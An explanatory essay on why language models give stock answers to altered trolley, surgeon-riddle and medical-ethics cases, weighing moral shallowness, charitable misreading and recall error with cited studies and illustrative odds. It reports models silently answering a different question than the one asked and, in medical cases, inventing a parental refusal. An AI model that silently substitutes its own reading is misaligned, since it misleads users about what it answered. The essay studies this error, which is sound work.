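# Wrong answers to altered moral dilemmas: shallow moral reasoning or charitable misreading?

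## The error and the two explanations for it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text in which famous dilemmas and riddles appear many times. When someone alters one of these puzzles so that its usual answer no longer fits, models often give the usual answer anyway. Some researchers take this error as a sign that the models' moral reasoning is superficial. Others think the model treats the alteration as a slip and answers the question the user probably meant. The first explanation would be a reason to distrust models' moral verdicts in general, while the second would make the error a minor fault at most.

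A simple moral example comes from *Misguided Attention* (2024), a public collection of such puzzles posted on the code-sharing site GitHub by the user cpldcpu. The prompt begins, "Imagine a runaway trolley is hurtling down a track towards five dead people." The reader can pull a lever to divert it onto a second track, "where one living person is tied up." The question is, "Do you pull the lever?"

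In the standard trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 essay by the philosopher Philippa Foot, a trolley will kill five living people on the main track unless somebody diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. The usual answer is that diverting it is permissible, because one death is less bad than five.

That standard problem is the *familiar original* of cpldcpu's prompt, and the prompt is an *altered item*, a version changed so that the usual answer is wrong or irrelevant. Because the five are already dead, pulling the lever would save nobody and kill a living person, so the answer is no. cpldcpu doesn't give this reasoning for the trolley prompt, and asks only that models solve all the puzzles "as they are stated, by logical deduction".

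A typical wrong answer repeats the stock reply to the original trolley problem, which is to pull the lever so that one person dies instead of five. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five models and includes recent examples of this reply to the standard problem. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 all judged pulling the lever permissible on utilitarian grounds, with a confidence of five out of five. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated reason was that the act minimizes harm "by sacrificing one life to save five". That reasoning is respectable for the standard problem but makes no sense for the altered one, where the sacrifice saves no one.

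It is harder to say how often models make this mistake. In the November 2024 version of the collection, cpldcpu noted that only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had solved the trolley prompt, but did not say how many times each model had tried. That note is out of date, since cpldcpu also wrote that models were getting steadily better at the collection, especially since OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Correct replies from newer models also need careful interpretation, because the prompt has been on the public web since 2024 and a model could have learned the answer to the altered version, just as it learned the answer to the original.

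### Moral shallowness

If someone knew that the five people on the track were already dead, sent the trolley over a living man anyway, and sincerely explained that this saved five lives, most of us would conclude that they had learned what people say about trolleys but not why. The charge of *moral shallowness* against language models is likewise that their moral verdicts follow the surface form of a scenario (a track, a lever, five against one) rather than its morally relevant facts.

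The dead-people prompt suits this charge because it is easy. In the familiar original, someone who counts lives will pull the lever, someone who thinks it worse to kill than to let die may refuse, and it is hard to call either wrong. Once the five are dead, both would leave the lever alone. A model that still pulls it has missed the fact on which both answers depend, rather than taken an unpopular side in a philosophical dispute. That is a plain failure on any account of moral competence that requires a judge to respond to such facts.

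The reasons that models give for their verdicts make the error more serious. On the standard problem, GPT-5.5 cited the principle that when every option involves harm, one should choose the option with the smallest loss of life. In the altered item, that principle forbids pulling the lever. A model that cites it and pulls the lever anyway cannot have derived its verdict from the principle, and must have reached the verdict some other way and added the principle afterwards. The same may well happen on the original problem, where nobody would notice because the principle supports the verdict. People who press the charge of shallow reasoning care about a puzzle with corpses in it because they suspect that the models' right answers don't come from the principles they cite either.

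### Charitable misreading

The opposing explanation starts from how people talk to each other. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the British philosopher H. P. Grice observed that conversation is normally a joint effort with an accepted purpose, and that the participants expect each other to contribute what the purpose requires at that stage. He called this the *cooperative principle* and placed four groups of maxims under it: give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (Quantity), say only what you believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner).

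Listeners use these maxims to work out what a speaker means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) retells one of his examples. A driver says she is low on gas, and her passenger replies that there is a station around the corner. He hasn't said that the station is open, but she infers that he thinks it is, since otherwise his remark would be no use to her. Grice called this kind of implied content *conversational implicature*.

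The dead-people prompt can also be read as a message from an ordinary user. Taken literally, it contains a question that hardly anyone needs to ask, but the wording is very close to that of a question people ask all the time. A listener who assumes that the user has a sensible purpose may well decide that the wording is a mistake and answer the common question instead. Grice compared conversation to baking together: if he needs sugar for the cake, he doesn't expect his helper to hand him salt. Similarly, if someone absent-mindedly asks for a cup of salt for a sponge cake, a good helper will hand them sugar. *Charitable misreading* is the corresponding behaviour in a model: it takes the alteration for a slip and answers the question it presumes the user meant. Defenders of this view say the same about altered versions of the surgeon riddle, an old puzzle about a doctor who cannot operate on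 a relative. If they are right, the "error" belongs to the tester, who wrote a misleading prompt and then penalized the model for trying to help.

This argument has some merit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grice's account covers situations in which both sides share a goal and know that they share it. A bare test prompt doesn't establish that shared understanding. The tester wants literal deduction, but the model has to infer this from three sentences.

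But Grice's theory isn't enough to support the defence. It explains how listeners recover implicatures, which speakers mean to convey, but not how they correct slips, which speakers don't mean at all. His maxims also support the literal reading. If speakers give no more information than the exchange needs, a user who writes "dead" for one track and "living" for the other probably had a reason for both words.

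A little arithmetic makes the point sharper. Whether a listener should suspect a slip depends on how common each intention is and on how likely each intention is to produce this exact wording:

$$\frac{P(\text{slip} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{deliberate} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{means original})}{P(\text{means altered})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{means original})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{means altered})}$$

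Suppose, to use invented figures, that a thousand users mean the familiar original for every one who means the altered item. Suppose also that a user who means the original types both "dead" and "living" by accident once in a million messages, and that a user who means the altered item words it this way one time in ten. The odds that a message with this wording is a slip are then 1,000 × (0.000001 / 0.1), or one to a hundred. Someone who thinks that nearly all users want the familiar original can raise the odds, but even odds would require 100,000 such users for every one who means the altered item. Charitable misreading is much more plausible for altered items that differ from the original by one missing or swapped word, because people often drop or swap single words.

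A helper who is asked for salt but hands over sugar, assuming that was what the person meant, will usually say so. A model that answers the question it presumes the user intended, without mentioning that the text reads differently, is making a *silent repair*. Grice distinguished a speaker who openly flouts a maxim from one who breaks it "quietly and unostentatiously" and so risks misleading the listener. Silent repair carries the same risk, since the user may really have meant that the people were dead. Even if charitable misreading fully explained the wrong answers, the model could still be criticized for a lack of candour, though not for a lack of moral understanding.

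### Recall error

People who argue over these two explanations tend to overlook a third, which is that the model may give the stored answer to the familiar original without taking the alteration into account. cpldcpu attributes the wrong answers to this *recall error*, arguing that the original is so frequent in the training data that the model mistakes the altered item for it. cpldcpu compares this to the Einstellung effect in human psychology, in which a familiar pattern triggers a practised routine that doesn't fit the case.

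To misread a dilemma charitably, a model must detect the alteration and then judge it to be a mistake. A recall error involves no judgment about the user, so it isn't charitable.

The rest of the collection shows fairly clearly that models also make recall errors on puzzles that have nothing to do with morality. In one item, a farmer has a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, but only needs to get the goat across the river, which takes one trip. Every model that cpldcpu tested gave the multi-trip solution to the original puzzle. Another item starts with a dead cat in Schrödinger's box and asks for the probability that the cat is alive. In November 2024, no model got this right consistently without extra cues. In a third, a man and his sheep want to cross a river in a boat that holds them both. Most models sent the boat back and forth, and some took precautions against the man eating the sheep. That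 mistake is not a moral failing, and it is also poor evidence for charitable misreading, since it is hard to think of a typo that would turn the original puzzle's wolf, goat and cabbage into one sheep and a boat with enough room.

cpldcpu also observed that some replies alternate between conflicting lines of reasoning, as if the model were solving both puzzles at once. This too is evidence against charitable misreading, because a model that had concluded that its user made a slip would have no reason to waver. One would expect wavering if the stored answer and the facts in the prompt both influenced the output and neither fully determined it.

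Recall error is distinct from moral shallowness, though a model that reached all its moral verdicts by recall would be morally shallow. Moral shallowness concerns how a model handles moral questions generally, while a recall error occurs on a single item whose wording is nearly identical to a text the model has encountered many times. A model could therefore get the dead-people prompt wrong every time and still judge an unfamiliar case on its facts.

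### Lacking an ability and failing to use it

This rests on a distinction that cognitive scientists borrowed from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt it to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. *Performance* is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. *Competence* is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, and a student who knows the material but panics performs badly despite being competent. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states, this means that a single success or failure on a test doesn't establish whether a system has a capacity.

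In these terms, moral shallowness is a claim about competence, while recall error is a claim about performance. Charitable misreading is harder to classify because its defenders dispute the standard for a good answer. They think a good answer serves the user's likely purpose, and by that standard the model may not have failed.

Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways a competent model can fail, all of which could apply to the dead-people prompt. The first is an irrelevant demand in the task, such as having to guess that the tester wants a literal reading. The second is too little computation. A model that must answer without writing out intermediate steps can fail on a problem it would solve with them, and cpldcpu's remark about o1 fits that pattern. The third, *mechanistic interference*, is the closest match. Here a model has learned a way to solve a problem, but another process disrupts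 it. Their example comes from small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). Nanda and colleagues found in 2022 that such a network can develop a general method for the sums while memorized answers still cause errors on new ones, until further training removes those answers. The example shows that a network can contain both a correct method and a memorized answer and still give the wrong output, but whether anything similar happens inside a large model with a trolley problem is a guess.

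The distinction is also easy to abuse. If every failure can be blamed on interference, no failure will ever count as evidence against a model's competence. One way to guard against this is to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the model then answers correctly. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) offers a small example of this kind of evidence. REAP is a prompting method that makes a model list the stated facts, with quotations, and rephrase the question before it answers. One of the test items is another altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is rolling away from the five people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, listed "away from five people" among the facts, noted that the problem didn't establish what the lever would do, and received full marks. A single graded reply proves very little, but if a model regularly fails when it answers immediately and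 succeeds after copying out the facts, then it had the ability and wasn't using it.

This may be little comfort to users, who experience only the model's performance, but it matters a great deal for diagnosing the error and deciding what a developer should try to fix.

### What each explanation predicts

A single wrong answer to the dead-people prompt fits all three explanations, so telling them apart requires changing the conditions. Some experimenters have added a *flag*, a statement in the prompt that the wording is deliberate or differs from the familiar original. Grice's theory supports this approach because it holds that speakers can cancel an implicature. The passenger who adds "but I don't know whether it is open" withdraws the suggestion that it is. A flag similarly withdraws the suggestion of a slip, so a charitable reader who has seen it no longer has a reason to assume a mistake.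 But a flag may also make the model attend to a word it had passed over, so an improvement doesn't by itself favour charitable misreading over recall error.

Another change is to use a *context-shifted item*, which retells the altered item in a new setting, keeping its logic but not its resemblance to the familiar original. The trolley might become a burst pipe, with five empty rooms and one occupied one. This removes both the stored answer and the famous question that a charitable reader would assume was intended, so it isolates moral shallowness but does not separate the other two explanations. To separate those, the most promising step is to have the model restate the question, because charitable misreading requires the model to have registered the alteration and recall error does not.

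| Explanation | The prompt carries a flag | The setting is unfamiliar | The model restates the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral shallowness | Errors largely persist | Errors persist | It mentions that the five are dead and still pulls the lever |
| Charitable misreading | Errors disappear | Errors disappear | It mentions the word "dead" and treats it as a slip |
| Recall error | Errors become rarer but may not disappear | Errors disappear | It describes the familiar original, or it notices the dead and corrects its answer |

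## The surgeon riddle and the claim that models correct a slip

People who defend these wrong answers as charitable misreadings have mostly discussed the surgeon riddle. *A riddle for the ages*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, gives the version its author heard from a fifth-grade teacher in 1970. A man and his young son are in a terrible car accident. The man dies, and the boy goes to hospital for emergency surgery. The surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy — this is my son." How can this be? The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group whose researchers later used an altered version in a published medical study, describes the riddle as a widely cited puzzle from the 1970s that highlights implicit gender bias.

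The puzzle depends on the father's death, which rules him out as the surgeon. Without it there is nothing to explain.

### A man and his cousin

One altered version started an argument on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where owendarko (2025) had asked readers in *Ask HN* to share a prompt that stumps every model. In this version, a man and his cousin are in a car crash. The man dies, the cousin goes to the emergency room, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the patient is the surgeon's son. The dead man is no longer the patient's father, so the surgeon could be either the father or the mother.

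One participant received a reply that called the cousin riddle a classic that challenges assumptions. It said that the surgeon was the boy's mother and that people miss this because they picture surgeons as men. The surgeon could be his mother, but the reply is wrong to offer this as the solution to a contradiction, because the text doesn't contain one. This makes the riddle a gentler test than the trolley problem with five people who are already dead, where the usual answer kills someone without saving anyone.

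Participants had mixed results when they pointed out the change. One reported that ChatGPT and DeepSeek usually kept repeating that the riddle challenges gender assumptions. Another asked whether it mattered that the first five words were "a man and his cousin". In the new reply, the model described the wording as "more subtle" and correctly concluded that the cousin must be the surgeon's son. A third tried the riddle on GPT-4o, which reached the same conclusion on a second attempt but added talk of a misdirection about the dead man. Later models have made similar errors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered "mother" to a version in which the surgeon completes "his preparations", and corrected itself when the user objected.

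### The typo defence

One participant defended the reply to the cousin riddle, which looked to them like useful behaviour rather than a mistake. They make typos in ChatGPT prompts all the time and are consistently impressed that it answers the intended question. Someone else argued that people who recognise a thing at a glance don't usually check the exact wording, because they assume the speaker isn't trying to trick them.

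These two remarks sound alike but support different explanations. Correcting a typo is charitable misreading, while failing to check the wording is the human equivalent of a recall error.

Commentators who wrote about the error at more length have favored the explanation that models recall the original riddle. In *On Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2025) tried a version in which a boy has been in a car accident and the surgeon says, "I can operate on this boy!" OpenAI's o3, then a new reasoning model, answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Mollick, who credits the idea to Colin Fraser and Riley Goodside, thinks the classic riddle appeared so often in o3's training data that the model failed to generalize to the new one. Some of his readers defended the answer as the correction of a typo. One compared it to the way AI corrects their own typing errors, and another had at first taken "can"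 for Mollick's typo.

Anthropic evidently regarded the behaviour as a fault. In February 2025, its system prompt for Claude 3.7 (the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation) required the model, when shown a classic puzzle, to quote each premise word for word "to confirm it's not dealing with a new variant". Drew Breunig, explaining the line in O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt*, wrote that a model will match an altered puzzle to the more common variant "and miss the edit". Anthropic would have had little reason to add the instruction if it had thought the model was correcting typos.

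The defence does have some support, because models repair sentences that look like slips. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gave the December 2022 version of ChatGPT sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and then asked a question that showed how it had interpreted them. ChatGPT chose the sensible, non-literal reading for 74% of the implausible sentences. The figure was 92% for sentences like this one, which can be fixed by adding a missing "to", and lower for sentences such as "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", where the "to" would have to be an accidental addition. People show the same pattern, probably because speakers drop words more easily than they insert them.

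A later experiment makes it less clear that such repairs reflect a judgment about the speaker. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) had models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, interpret implausible sentences either alone or while doing a second task. With the second task, the models gave many more of the implausible sentences a plausible meaning. The second task doesn't make the speaker more likely to have slipped, so some of these apparent repairs probably came from careless reading. A distracted reader can reasonably rely more on expectation, and some of the models' answers did fit that kind of rational inference. But such a reader is making up for their own poor reading, whereas the typo defence requires an error by the user.

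### How likely is the slip?

Linguists have a theory of when such repairs are reasonable. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) builds on the idea that conversation is a *noisy channel*, in which a speaker's words can differ from the intended message. A rational listener picks the message the speaker most likely meant, based on both how well each candidate fits the words and how likely this speaker is to mean it. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) offers some evidence that people do something similar with sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine until one tries to say what they mean. Probabilities calculated from the noisy-channel formula helped to explain how strong this illusion was.

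As with the dead-people prompt, the odds of a slip are the prior odds times the chance of producing this text by a slip, divided by the chance of producing it on purpose. Imagine that a million users send a chatbot some form of the surgeon riddle, and that 990,000 want the original and 10,000 want the cousin version, so the prior odds are 99 to 1. These numbers and all those that follow are illustrative. Suppose everyone who wants the cousin version writes "cousin". If one in a hundred of the others writes "cousin" by mistake, the chatbot receives 9,900 accidental cousin riddles and 10,000 deliberate ones. The two readings are then about equally likely, and a model that assumed a slip would be guessing. If only one in 10,000 makes the mistake, 99 cousin riddles are accidental, and the literal reading is about 100 times as likely as a slip.

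Which rate is closer to the truth depends on the kind of slip. "Cousin" is an unlikely typing error for "son". Two of the replies that users posted quote the riddle back, and in both the word appears twice, once for the crash and once for the trip to the emergency room. If each "cousin" were a separate accident with a chance of one in a hundred, the chance of both would be one in 10,000. But a user who misremembered the riddle would write "cousin" both times, and that counts as one mistake. The defence is therefore stronger when the slip is misremembering, though its supporters usually talk about typos.

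Who is speaking also affects whether listeners correct a sentence. Wu and Cai describe an experiment by Gibson and colleagues in which people more often supplied the missing "to" in the candle sentence when the speaker had a strong foreign accent, presumably because they trusted the wording less. A chatbot that receives many badly typed messages might reasonably correct its users' wording more readily too. But careless typists usually make several errors, so a message with no other errors gives little reason to think the altered wording is a slip.

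One of Mollick's readers tried to prove the typo defence by rewriting the riddle with a "fater", a "sergeon" and a boy who is "my sun", confident that a model would understand it. No doubt it would, but the comparison fails because nobody writes "sergeon" on purpose, so the formula divides by almost zero and gives enormous odds of a slip. "Cousin" is a real word that leaves the story coherent, and some people do write it on purpose.

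The prior odds of 99 to 1 may also favour the defence too much. The riddle is more than fifty years old, and most people who can recite it already know the answer. Many of those who type it into a chatbot are probably testing the chatbot, and every published example of the error encourages more people to try. A model that took its prior from the training data would greatly overestimate the chance of a slip, because that data reflects how often people have written the riddle down, not how often users want it solved.

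The closing question gives defenders a better argument. Mollick's version ends with "How is this possible?", which makes sense only if something in the story seems impossible. A user who believes there is a puzzle may well have meant the version that contains one. This is a reason to think a slip is more likely, though it's unclear by how much, and a tester would add the same question to mislead the model.

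### An added clause

Goodside's own version is much harder to read as a slip. The speaker is an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father", who says he can't operate on the boy because the boy is his son. This version also ends with "How is this possible?", though the answer, that the surgeon is the father, is already in the prompt.

The sentence adds eight words ("emphatically male" and "who is also the boy's father") to a plain mention of "the surgeon". A person who meant to write the original riddle would have had to add all eight by accident, and the added words would have had to form good English, agree with each other and rule out the riddle's usual answer. In the table, each change is a separate slip with an illustrative chance of one in a hundred, and the prior odds stay at 99 to 1.

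| Altered wording | Slips needed | Chance of all of them | Slip against deliberate wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cousin" for "son", through one lapse of memory | 1 | 1 in 100 | About even |
| "Cousin" for "son", mistyped twice | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 to 100 |
| Mollick's version: "can" for "can't", no father in the crash, no "he's my son" | 3 | 1 in a million | About 1 to 10,000 |
| Goodside's version: eight added words | 8 | 1 in 10 million billion | About 1 to 100 trillion |

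The last row shouldn't be taken literally, because real slips aren't independent, and someone might paste in a whole clause at once. But the pasted clause would have to give away the answer by chance, and even if that happened once in a million messages, the literal reading would be about 10,000 times more likely. People also seem to be sensitive to the number of changes. In the experiment by Gibson and colleagues, the foreign accent led to more repairs when the sensible sentence was one edit away, but not when it was two edits away.

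Linguistic research also supports taking an added description seriously. Wu and Cai report that a listener who hears "pick up the tall cup" looks sooner at the tall cup if a short one is also in view, because the listener assumes that the speaker said "tall" for a reason. The effect disappears when the speaker's earlier descriptions have been unreliable. Nothing in Goodside's sentence suggests an unreliable speaker, and "emphatically" is a very clear sign that the description is deliberate.

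If models weighed up slips in this way, the error should be common for small changes and almost vanish for Goodside's sentence, but in May 2025 models were still making it. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gave the sentence to Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 4, both in the Claude app and without a system prompt. Each time it answered that the boy must have two fathers. That same month, Mistral's chatbot Le Chat responded to the sentence by saying that the surgeon was the boy's mother, which contradicts the prompt.

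Claude's answer is the more informative of the two. Claude acknowledged that the surgeon in the user's version was male, so it had registered the change and not treated it as a slip. But it also supposed that the boy's other father had died in the crash. The crash and the dead man come from the familiar original and are absent from Goodside's sentence. The model seems to have updated the surgeon's sex but kept the rest of the old story, including the assumption that something in it needed explaining. This is neither charitable misreading nor a pure recall error, since Claude did not give the stored answer, "mother."

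Anthropic had by then removed the instruction about classic puzzles. Breunig, in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025), called such lines "hot-fixes" and thought the company had almost certainly replaced them with further training, since Claude 4 could count the letters in "strawberry" without help. Willison's test suggests the training hadn't fixed the problem with riddles. When he put the old instruction back, the model quoted the whole altered sentence, pointed out how it differed from the traditional riddle, and proposed two fathers again. Willison had to prompt it several more times before it answered that there was no riddle. A few conversations with one model that is now more than a year old can't show how common this error is, but they show that a model can quote the altered words and still answer wrongly.

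### Repairing without saying so

A second argument against the typo defence is that the replies don't mention a suspected slip. Someone who suspects a slip usually mentions it. One of Mollick's readers thought the best answer to his riddle would have been to point out the possible error and check before going on. The first reply to the cousin riddle did neither. When users then drew attention to the cousin, the replies they posted treated the altered text as a cleverer puzzle and didn't explain that the model had taken the word for a mistake. A chatbot's later comments are poor evidence of how it produced an earlier answer, but these don't support charitable misreading.

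In the example where the two readings are about equally likely, a chatbot that silently corrects the question and always answers the original riddle gives the wrong answer to 10,000 of the 19,900 people who sent the cousin version, and none of them learns that it answered a different question. It could serve everyone by adding one sentence, such as "If you meant the classic riddle, the surgeon is his mother; as written, it could be either parent." The system prompt that Willison examined already includes a similar instruction for Claude to check, if uncertain, whether a user's message contains a false statement or presupposition.

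Defenders can reply that people routinely repair each other's speech without comment. Listeners in the candle experiments recovered the sensible meaning and moved on. Wu and Cai also describe studies of brain activity in which a native speaker's grammatical error produces a late response that researchers commonly interpret as a sign of repair, while the listener keeps listening. Conversation would be tedious if everyone announced every correction, so on this view a model that doesn't mention "cousin" is only being polite.

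This reply is good enough that a model's silence can't count as proof of a recall error. But a silent repair is riskier in the riddle than in the human examples. Hardly anybody could mean that a mother gave her daughter to a candle, so a listener who supplies the missing "to" is very unlikely to misunderstand. Someone could easily mean that a surgeon won't operate on his own son, and a silent repair then changes the answer. The participants in the candle experiments were also answering questions about what the speaker intended, so they had no occasion to remark on the wording, whereas a chatbot can do so anywhere in its reply. The one that answered the cousin riddle had room to explain the stereotype about male surgeons, so brevity can't explain why it didn't mention the cousin.

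## Medical ethics cases in which the conflict has been removed

Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2024), four doctors who study AI in medicine, tested whether models make the same kind of error in medical ethics, where, unlike in the surgeon riddle, a wrong answer could do harm. In *ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics*, they gave several models lateral thinking puzzles and well-known medical ethics cases. They altered each ethics case so that the text already settled the usual dilemma, but the models often debated it anyway. In their version of the surgeon riddle, the father is the surgeon and the mother is a social worker, yet models still answered that the surgeon was the mother.

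The preprint appeared in September 2024, soon after OpenAI released o1, and npj Digital Medicine published the work in July 2025 as *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*. For the journal article, the team ran each question ten times across seven models, according to a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025). Repeating questions helps because models can answer the same medical question differently between runs. In a 2026 study of unsafe clinical instructions, described in Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, about one in five groups of ten matched runs contained more than one category of answer.

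The error was common in the ethics cases. According to Mount Sinai, where two of the four doctors work, "some" models got the surgeon riddle wrong and "many" got the transfusion case wrong. In the preprint, o1 recognized the alteration in only a few instances.

### Parents who have already agreed

Medical ethics courses often teach the transfusion case, in which a child will die without a blood transfusion and the parents refuse it on religious grounds. Doctors normally need the parents' consent to treat a young child, but they also have a duty to protect the child, who is too young to have chosen the parents' faith. Parental authority therefore conflicts with the child's welfare. The usual answer is that the child's life comes first, so the hospital asks a court for permission or, if there is no time, the doctors give the transfusion without it.

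Soffer and colleagues changed one fact in the case, so that the parents had consented to the transfusion. Parental authority and the child's welfare then both favour giving it, so the doctors should proceed and have nobody to overrule. According to Mount Sinai, many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

Unlike in the trolley prompt with five dead people, the stock answer here leads to the right act, because a doctor who overrides an imaginary refusal still gives the child blood. The harm comes from how the doctor gets there, which might involve calling the hospital's lawyers, applying to a court and treating cooperative parents as opponents while the child waits. Taken literally, overriding these parents would mean withholding the blood, which is surely not the intended advice.

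The models got a fact wrong, but they put the child's life above the parents' beliefs, as most ethicists would, so the case is not strong evidence of moral shallowness.

Someone who misheard "agreed" as "refused" would give the same advice, and nobody would question their values. Critics who call the model's moral reasoning shallow can answer that responding to the facts of a case is a large part of moral judgment, and that a model could have copied the priority from a textbook.

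### A disclosure that has already happened

In another alteration, patients had "already disclosed critical information". In the textbook dilemma about disclosure, a doctor's duty of confidentiality conflicts with someone else's safety. For example, a patient has a sexually transmitted infection and won't tell his partner. The partner may catch it if the doctor keeps quiet, but a warning would take away the patient's privacy and might stop other patients from confiding in their doctors. The usual advice is to persuade the patient to tell the partner himself, and to consider warning the partner only if he still refuses.

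Once the patient has told his partner, a warning would tell the partner nothing new, so the argument for breaking confidentiality no longer applies. Soffer and colleagues report that the models still discussed the standard debate as if it were unresolved. A doctor who followed the usual advice would press the patient to do something he had already done, or discuss his illness with his partner for no reason.

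A sensible adviser has more to say in this case than in the transfusion case. Parents consent to the hospital directly, but a doctor often has only the patient's word that he has told his partner, and he may have left something out. It would be reasonable to advise the doctor to check what the partner knows, with the patient's permission, and a grader shouldn't count that advice as a failure to notice the disclosure.

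### Debating the dilemma or inventing a refusal

The published descriptions of the transfusion result differ. In the preprint, the models "continued to discuss standard ethical debates" after the parents had consented, whereas in Mount Sinai's account they recommended overriding a refusal, which is a worse error.

A reply can acknowledge that the parents have agreed and then explain what doctors do when parents refuse. This is accurate, and some of it may be useful, since parents can change their minds. A reply that discusses the general debate without mentioning the consent is less helpful, because the reader can't tell whether the debate is meant to apply to this family. Only a reply that states or assumes that these parents refuse gets the case wrong. A grader who marks all three kinds of reply as failures will report a much higher error rate than one who marks only the third.

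Charitable misreading can explain the general discussions fairly well. According to the journal article, medical schools are starting to use ethics tutorials based on ChatGPT, and a student who pastes in a transfusion case probably wants to hear the arguments. Mind Matters, which is critical of chatbots, doubted that any dilemma remains once the parents consent. A defender of the models could use this point to support charitable misreading, since people rarely ask for ethical advice about a case with no ethical problem, and a user who does presumably has the usual problem in mind.

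How far this excuses an invented refusal depends on the question at the end of the prompt. "What should the doctors do?" has an easy answer and doesn't imply any conflict. But "Should the doctors override the parents?" implies that the parents object, which contradicts the rest of the text. A reader then has to discard either that implication or the statement about consent, and it isn't absurd to discard the statement.

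As in the surgeon riddle, the wording also affects how plausible it is that the change was a mistake. A writer could accidentally leave "not" out of "the parents do not consent", but is unlikely to explain by mistake that the parents have agreed despite their faith.

Charitable misreading also requires models to be ready to doubt the text, and other medical studies suggest that they rarely are by default. A Mount Sinai team tested six models on 300 physician-written cases containing fabricated diseases, laboratory values or clinical signs. Without safeguards, models went along with the fabrications in up to 83% of cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). A one-sentence warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced the errors (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*). A larger study, summarized in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI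 Lie?*, tested nine models with more than a million prompts and found that they can repeat false medical claims when these appear in realistic hospital notes.

The comparison is inexact because an invented disease has no famous counterpart that the user might have meant. Still, models that accept a nonexistent disease seem less likely to doubt a plain statement that both parents have agreed to a transfusion.

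### Fast thinking and familiar patterns

Soffer and colleagues explain the errors with a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized. Type 1 thinking is fast and intuitive and relies on familiar patterns, while Type 2 thinking is slow and deliberate. On their account, models often show Type 1 thinking where a case calls for Type 2. People make Type 1 errors too, but they may notice that a situation needs more thought and slow down.

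o1 is an awkward case for this account. Its long reasoning is as close to Type 2 as a language model gets, yet o1 improved only a little on its predecessors. Soffer and colleagues respond that even a model trained to reason in steps may follow sequences it met very often in training, such as clichéd puzzles and familiar ethical dilemmas. That is a recall error, and the contrast between fast and slow adds little to it. If a model reasons at length about a refusal that nobody made, more time won't necessarily help.

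The experiment can show that models make this error, but not why. It used a small number of puzzles and cases, and all the models it tested are now more than a year old. The researchers didn't tell the models that the parents' consent was a deliberate part of the case. They also didn't test whether the models had missed this detail, for example by asking "Have the parents agreed?" after each reply.

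### Larger experiments on diagnosis

The closest follow-ups concern diagnosis, where wrong answers are easier to identify. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of patient histories covering 49 diseases. One history in each pair is a typical case. The other keeps most of the same details but replaces the symptoms that distinguish the disease from a close alternative, so that the alternative becomes the correct diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% of them sound.

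Chen and colleagues then measured how often a model that had diagnosed the typical case correctly gave the same diagnosis for the altered one:

$$\text{Bias Trap Rate} = \frac{\text{typical case right, same diagnosis repeated for altered case}}{\text{typical case right}}$$

The denominator leaves out typical cases that the model got wrong, so the measure doesn't penalize a model for lacking knowledge of the original disease. Of the 17 systems tested, the leading models did well on the typical cases but had high trap rates.

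They also found that GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptoms entirely in more than 35% of its errors. In others, it acknowledged the symptoms but analysed them too little, or argued its way back to the familiar diagnosis. The transfusion study lacks this breakdown, so it can't distinguish a model that recommends a court order because it overlooked the parents' consent from one that mentions the consent and then reasons past it.

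These results also count against charitable misreading as a general explanation. The model makes a similar mistake with a patient's list of symptoms, which isn't a garbled version of a famous text and so gives the model no well-known question to restore. The parallel with ethics is imperfect, though, because the typical picture of a disease misleads the model here, rather than a particular story it has seen many times.

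For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient is taking an anticoagulant, a drug that can cause bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. GPT-4o still answered that a brain haemorrhage was possible, because the patient's brainwave recording was abnormal. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%, compared with an average of 66% for five physicians.

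About half of the questions included an option to seek more information, which was an obvious choice for a model that treated the description as possibly mistaken. In the question about the missing brain, asking for more of the patient's history was the correct answer, and GPT-4o didn't choose it.

Answers to ethical questions can rarely be marked so clearly. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* presents models with dilemmas in which principles such as autonomy and beneficence conflict and reasonable physicians disagree. This design can show which values a model prioritizes, but not whether it has missed the decisive fact. Soffer and colleagues removed the conflict, which makes such a mistake visible.

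### The cost to a clinician

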